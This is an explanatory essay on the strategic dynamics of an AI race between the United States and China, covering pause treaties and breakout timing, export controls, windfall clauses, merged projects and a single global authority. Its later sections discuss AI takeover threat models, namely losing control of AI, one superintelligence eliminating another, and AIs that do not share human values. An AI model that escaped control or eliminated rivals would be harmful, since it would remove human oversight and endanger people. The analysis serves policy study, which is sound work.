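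These dates are illustrative and don't predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, but took the speed of AI progress and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The payoffs in his main example assume milder risks than that. When he uses the 75% figure instead, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating follower go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring helps. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, a pause has less benefit and cooperation ends almost immediately.

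The model also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a decisive defeat. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but a leader that restarts after the full 36 months still reaches the final milestone first. A breakout would be much less tempting if all that mattered was who reached that milestone first. However, even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout at the start would have about a 51% chance of success in the model.

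Whatever the exact numbers, the time to respond shrinks whenever compute grows during a pause. This is especially serious for long pauses. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. A treaty could slow the loss of response time by limiting the production of chips as well as their use. Scher and colleagues also consider dismantling existing chips and the factories that supply them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep the benefits of today's AI.

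### Do export controls make a deal more likely?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, although it loosened the rules in late 2025. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry in that period (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Supporters of the controls also see them as a bargaining tool. They argue that China has little reason to accept a pause if it expects to win the race, so the United States shouldn't give away its advantage before negotiations start.

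Critics reply that the United States and China have plenty of leverage over each other but very little trust. What one government considers defensive can look like aggression to the other, which then races harder. Export controls on chips also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If China succeeded, verification would be harder, because inspectors rely on a narrow supply chain. For now, the controls make verification easier because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, concentrating compute in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

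A change to the running example shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose export controls give A 70% of the prize in a mutual race and B 30%, while advancing alone is still worth 63 to either of them. The race is then worth 42 to A and 18 to B.

If a pause divides the prize equally, B gains 29.5 by agreeing to it, and a 34% chance of detection is enough to keep B from cheating. This is the supporters' case. But A gains only 5.5, and keeping A from cheating takes a 74% chance of detection. If the pause preserves the 70–30 split, it is worth 28.5 to B, a gain of only 10.5, and deterring B takes a 77% chance of detection. Gan's model has the same pattern. If the leader would get 60% of the control over AI after a race, and a pause preserves that share, cooperation ends at month 2.9 instead of 18.9.

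Leverage may therefore get China to negotiate, but it won't sustain a deal that makes American superiority permanent. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also argue that China won't accept permanent second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat gives China a reason to sign if signing would remove it, unlike controls that stay in place regardless.

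Export controls could also give the leader more time to respond to a breakout. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends this to 13.5 months, and halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread extends it to 14.9. Protecting algorithms from theft might therefore help as much as restricting chips, and would probably provoke China less.

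### Where the US–China talks stand

Before the US-China AI dialogue in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that an agreement would need mutual self-interest rather than trust. It also warned that important groups might not engage with the idea of pacing AI development until Washington or Beijing treated it as at least possible. The hotline for AI incidents associated with that month's state visit is a more modest measure. A hotline can help a government find out whether a rival's AI has caused an accident or carried out an attack, but it does not limit development or show whether anyone is holding back.

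At the beginning of December, supporters of a deal to slow down AI development were still hoping to negotiate one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to reach an agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

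In the running example, this means risking the payoff of 7 for a chance at 47.5. The American lead makes the risk bearable for a while, because China would need time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take around six months, half the time in Gan's example. That leaves very little time to negotiate a treaty and start inspections.

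## Would sharing the profits, merging the projects or creating a single authority end the race?

As well as using inspectors to make cheating riskier, rivals could agree to make it less rewarding. In the running example, a party that advances alone takes 90 of the 100, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. Suppose both parties agree that a lone winner will keep *w* and give the rest to the loser. Advancing alone is then worth 0.7*w*. If *w* is below about 68, this is less than the 47.5 from joint restraint, so a party would lose by cheating.

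If its rival races, a party that holds back now gets 0.7(100 − *w*) as the loser. Once *w* is below about 57, this is more than the 30 it would get by racing too, so holding back is best whatever the rival does. Neither side has to catch a breakout in time any more, but the loser must be able to collect its share.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, drew up the best-known plan for sharing AI profits. Companies would voluntarily sign a binding contract to donate part of any historically unprecedented profits from advanced AI. What they owe depends on their annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The illustrative scale works like income tax brackets:

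| Slice of annual profits, as a share of gross world product | Part of that slice owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. If a signatory earned $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, it would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to about $488 billion, or 10% of its profits.

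Signing costs a company little because such profits are unlikely. A shorter version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019) by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, supposes that a company has a 1% chance of owing this sum every year from 2060. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected cost of the promise is about $649 million today, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers and to avoid heavy taxes or nationalisation. The bargain gets worse for the company as the profits get closer, so O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign early.

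The two papers on sharing windfall profits say very little about racing. They are mainly about unemployment and inequality, though the shorter paper suggests that spreading the benefits internationally could "diminish adversarial international competition". The full report mostly treats competition as a possible objection, since investors might prefer companies that haven't signed. It tentatively suggests letting signatories pay in shares, so that they can still offer new investors a first claim on the windfall.

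On the illustrative scale, the clause would not stop either rival in the running example from cheating, because it takes money from rivals who share the prize as well as from a lone winner. It narrows the gap between their winnings most if the whole prize is 20% of gross world product. A lone winner then keeps about 61 of its 90, while rivals who share keep about 41 each. Cheating is worth 0.7 × 61, or about 43, which is still more than the 0.95 × 41, or about 39, that each rival can expect from joint restraint. A steeper scale could make restraint worth more than cheating, but the money would still go to good causes and not to the loser, so rivals would still fear falling behind.

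### When donations would make rivals more careful

That fear shrinks if the rivals care about what the donations achieve. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. If the winner has promised to give everything away, each firm gets the same benefit whoever wins, so no firm has a reason to cut safety. A firm deciding whether to sign the clause compares that benefit with its chances in a dangerous race.

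In the paper's main example, two firms with moderate enmity can see each other's capabilities, and the formulas put the chance of disaster at about 23%. Both firms gain from pledging the entire windfall if they value donated money at least about 60% as much as money they keep. In the bitter race, where the chance of disaster is 67%, they need to value it only one-sixth as much. Firms therefore have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, which is the paper's most encouraging result. Still, it is a lot to expect a company's shareholders to value donated money 60% as much as their own.

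Bova and colleagues also find that firms seldom want to abandon the clause once they learn who is ahead, so they conclude that the promise is credible. But this finding only covers a leader that hasn't won yet. A firm that already has its windfall gains nothing more from the clause and would rather keep the money. They acknowledge that such a firm might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. They also assume that every competitor signs and that the prize can be divided, which may be true of market share but not of a decisive military advantage.

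O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their clause shares profits but leaves control of the AI in private hands. They also concede that a signatory that owed large sums would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers to avoid paying. They suggest giving the fund that collects the money a stake in the company, or access to any AI that would help the company in court.

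A windfall clause may be hard to enforce. A law student's post, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, warns that English courts might treat a term needed for adequate damages as a penalty and strike it out. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* began a study of the clause's viability in key jurisdictions, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

A forum post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause could make winning the race more attractive. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company normally has a claim to 10% of its profits. If the company donates half its profits and the chief executive picks the causes, he or she keeps 5% and directs another 50%. Many technology executives are politically active and disagree with one another, so they might fear a rival company's enormous charitable budget more than its rich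 shareholders.

One reader replied that O'Keefe and colleagues would send the money to a trust outside the company's control. The post's author answered that no company seemed to have set up such a trust, and that managers would have great discretion over its makeup. The post's remedy is for all companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance. This would also reduce the fear of losing, because each company would know that a rival's victory would pay for causes it had also chosen.

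### What companies have promised so far

No frontier developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI had a similar rule that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Companies can also renegotiate a promise before the condition that triggers it is met. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included terms that depended on whether OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to make OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison read as the end of that clause. The fund that holds a Windfall Clause could refuse such a change if it were independent enough.

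The offers made in 2026 are simpler. In July, Sam Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. In October, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund within the company if stockholders approve. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the companies have not decided who will choose the beneficiaries. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want protection from regulation and Chinese competition.

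Whatever the motive, sharing a flat 5% of profits does nothing to slow the race. A company would give up 5% of its payoff whether it advanced alone (63) or held back (47.5), so it would still get more by advancing.

The rivals' incentives would change if they held shares in each other. In the running example, each would need about 28% of the other to remove the temptation to cheat, and about 41% to make holding back the best choice in every case. Competitors with stakes that large could expect antitrust trouble. At 50%, they would have the same financial interests as a merged company.

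A leading country can share technology with a rival, even though governments can't buy shares in each other. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country behind gives up one risky kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because the shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, whereas a promise of money later depends on the winner's honesty. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor so large that the follower can't credibly threaten to race.

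### Two kinds of "CERN for AI"

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets scientists from many countries use machines that few countries could afford alone. People who call for a "CERN for AI" can mean two very different things.

Some people want a shared research centre. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described a plan for large AI computing centres as "akin to a CERN for AI". Such centres may help smaller companies and pay for useful safety research, but they leave every existing competitor in place with the same payoffs as before, and may add a new competitor.

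Others want a merged project, one jointly governed effort that replaces the competitors. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and ban such development everywhere else. Their paper sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban, but without the ban MAGIC would be one more competitor.

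Rivals have plenty to gain from merging. In the running example, two equal rivals would each prefer joining a merged project that holds back over racing if they got more than about 32% of the prize. If export controls had given A an advantage, so that a race was worth 42 to A and 18 to B, A would want at least 44% and B at least 19%. Many splits would satisfy both.

Agreeing on who controls a joint project is harder than agreeing on how to share the profits. Forethought, a research group, suggested in 2025 that an international AI project could copy Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Members' votes depended on their investment, so the United States began with about 61% of the votes, but it lost its majority as the consortium grew. This system makes joining attractive to the leading country, but China is unlikely to accept an American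 majority over a technology that might decide wars. The United States and China could instead require both governments to approve each large training run. They would also have to agree on what the AI is for. Medical research would be easy to accept, but fundamental physics would be harder because it might lead to new weapons.

Members could also leave and take what they had learned with them. The race would then restart with better-informed competitors, unless the project kept control of the chips.

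A merger that leaves out some competitors can lower the risk of disaster, but it may also provoke them. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, merging five bitterly hostile teams into two lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. But that result assumes that merging doesn't change how hostile the teams are. If the United States merged its companies' projects, or combined them with those of its allies, China might see this as an attempt to win and speed up its own work.

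A company can also promise, without a treaty, to merge with a rival. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. OpenAI has never invoked this promise, and in 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic and Google.

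The charter lets OpenAI judge whether a rival qualifies and leaves the terms to be settled once one does. In the running example, assisting a careful leader that keeps 90 of the prize is worth 9.5, while racing is worth 30. OpenAI would therefore need a much larger share to gain more from helping its rival than from racing.

### One authority above all competitors

Rivals can leave any of these arrangements, or cheat on them, when circumstances change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton avoids this. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world government would qualify, as would a dictatorship or a set of global norms that includes effective enforcement.

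*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) adds a reason to want a single authority. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Sooner or later, humanity may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Survival would require much more effective policing if individuals could use the technology to cause mass destruction, and much more effective global governance if it gave states strong reasons to do harm, as an arms race can. Bostrom sees this as a reason for such powers, to be weighed against the danger of abuse.

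Alexander's hope for a single authority rests on a similar argument. A ruler who ended competition within one country would still have to compete with other countries, so only an authority over all countries can end competition for good. Alexander's candidate is a superintelligent AI.

One objection to a singleton is that its mistakes could be permanent. When one country adopts a disastrous policy, others can avoid it and sometimes defeat or outlast that country, but a singleton would have no rivals to do this. Its defenders can reply that a singleton need not keep the same rulers forever. Voters in a democratic singleton could replace its leaders and reverse its policies, just as they can in a country that no region is free to leave.

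That reply works only if the leaders let voters replace them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that whoever controls an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own country's institutions. Elections and courts would then depend on the goodwill of a few people. One safeguard would be an AI that put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone would have time to develop such an AI during a race.

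If the singleton is itself an AI, having several AIs instead might be safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on whether to expect one superintelligence or several, imagine that each has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single superintelligence would then give humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome, while among many, about a tenth would be on humanity's side and could form alliances. They tentatively prefer having many, but admit that people could die in a long war between AI systems. If such wars were likely enough, a single superintelligence might be safer.

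Even if the race produced several superintelligences, they might not coexist for long. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI eliminates the second if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second's delay plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If the second is months behind and an attack takes days to prepare, the first wins. A single authority could therefore emerge from the race without anyone agreeing to it.

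### The race to become the singleton

The prospect of a single authority can make the race worse if nobody has settled who will control it. Suppose the winner in the running example takes all 100 instead of 90. Advancing alone is then worth 70 instead of 63, which increases the temptation to cheat. Holding back while a rival advances is worth nothing, which increases the fear of losing.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a project would be self-defeating. They accept its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then consider how a rival would respond.

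A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could, or steal the technology and keep pace. The United States could avoid an attack if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then the rival wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but the power supply and chips would probably reveal it. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but in a race that close nobody would have time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

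A country that escaped war could still lose control of its AI. A decisive advantage requires AI progress too fast for rivals to match, and Katzke and Futerman point out that it would be just as hard to develop methods for controlling AI quickly enough. If the country kept control, it would still face the danger to its own democracy.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that holds back gets nothing. With these numbers, a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. That threshold was 89% in the assurance game at the start, where advancing alone was worth almost as much as joint restraint. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much winning would be worth after accounting for the risks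 of war, loss of control and tyranny.

Even a government that accepts the argument might race if it can't stop its rival. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. They propose verification, which they think is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is harder to believe now than in 2024, because the companies that sell the most capable civilian models are also the ones closest to superintelligence. Inspectors would find it hard to allow civilian AI while preventing superintelligence.
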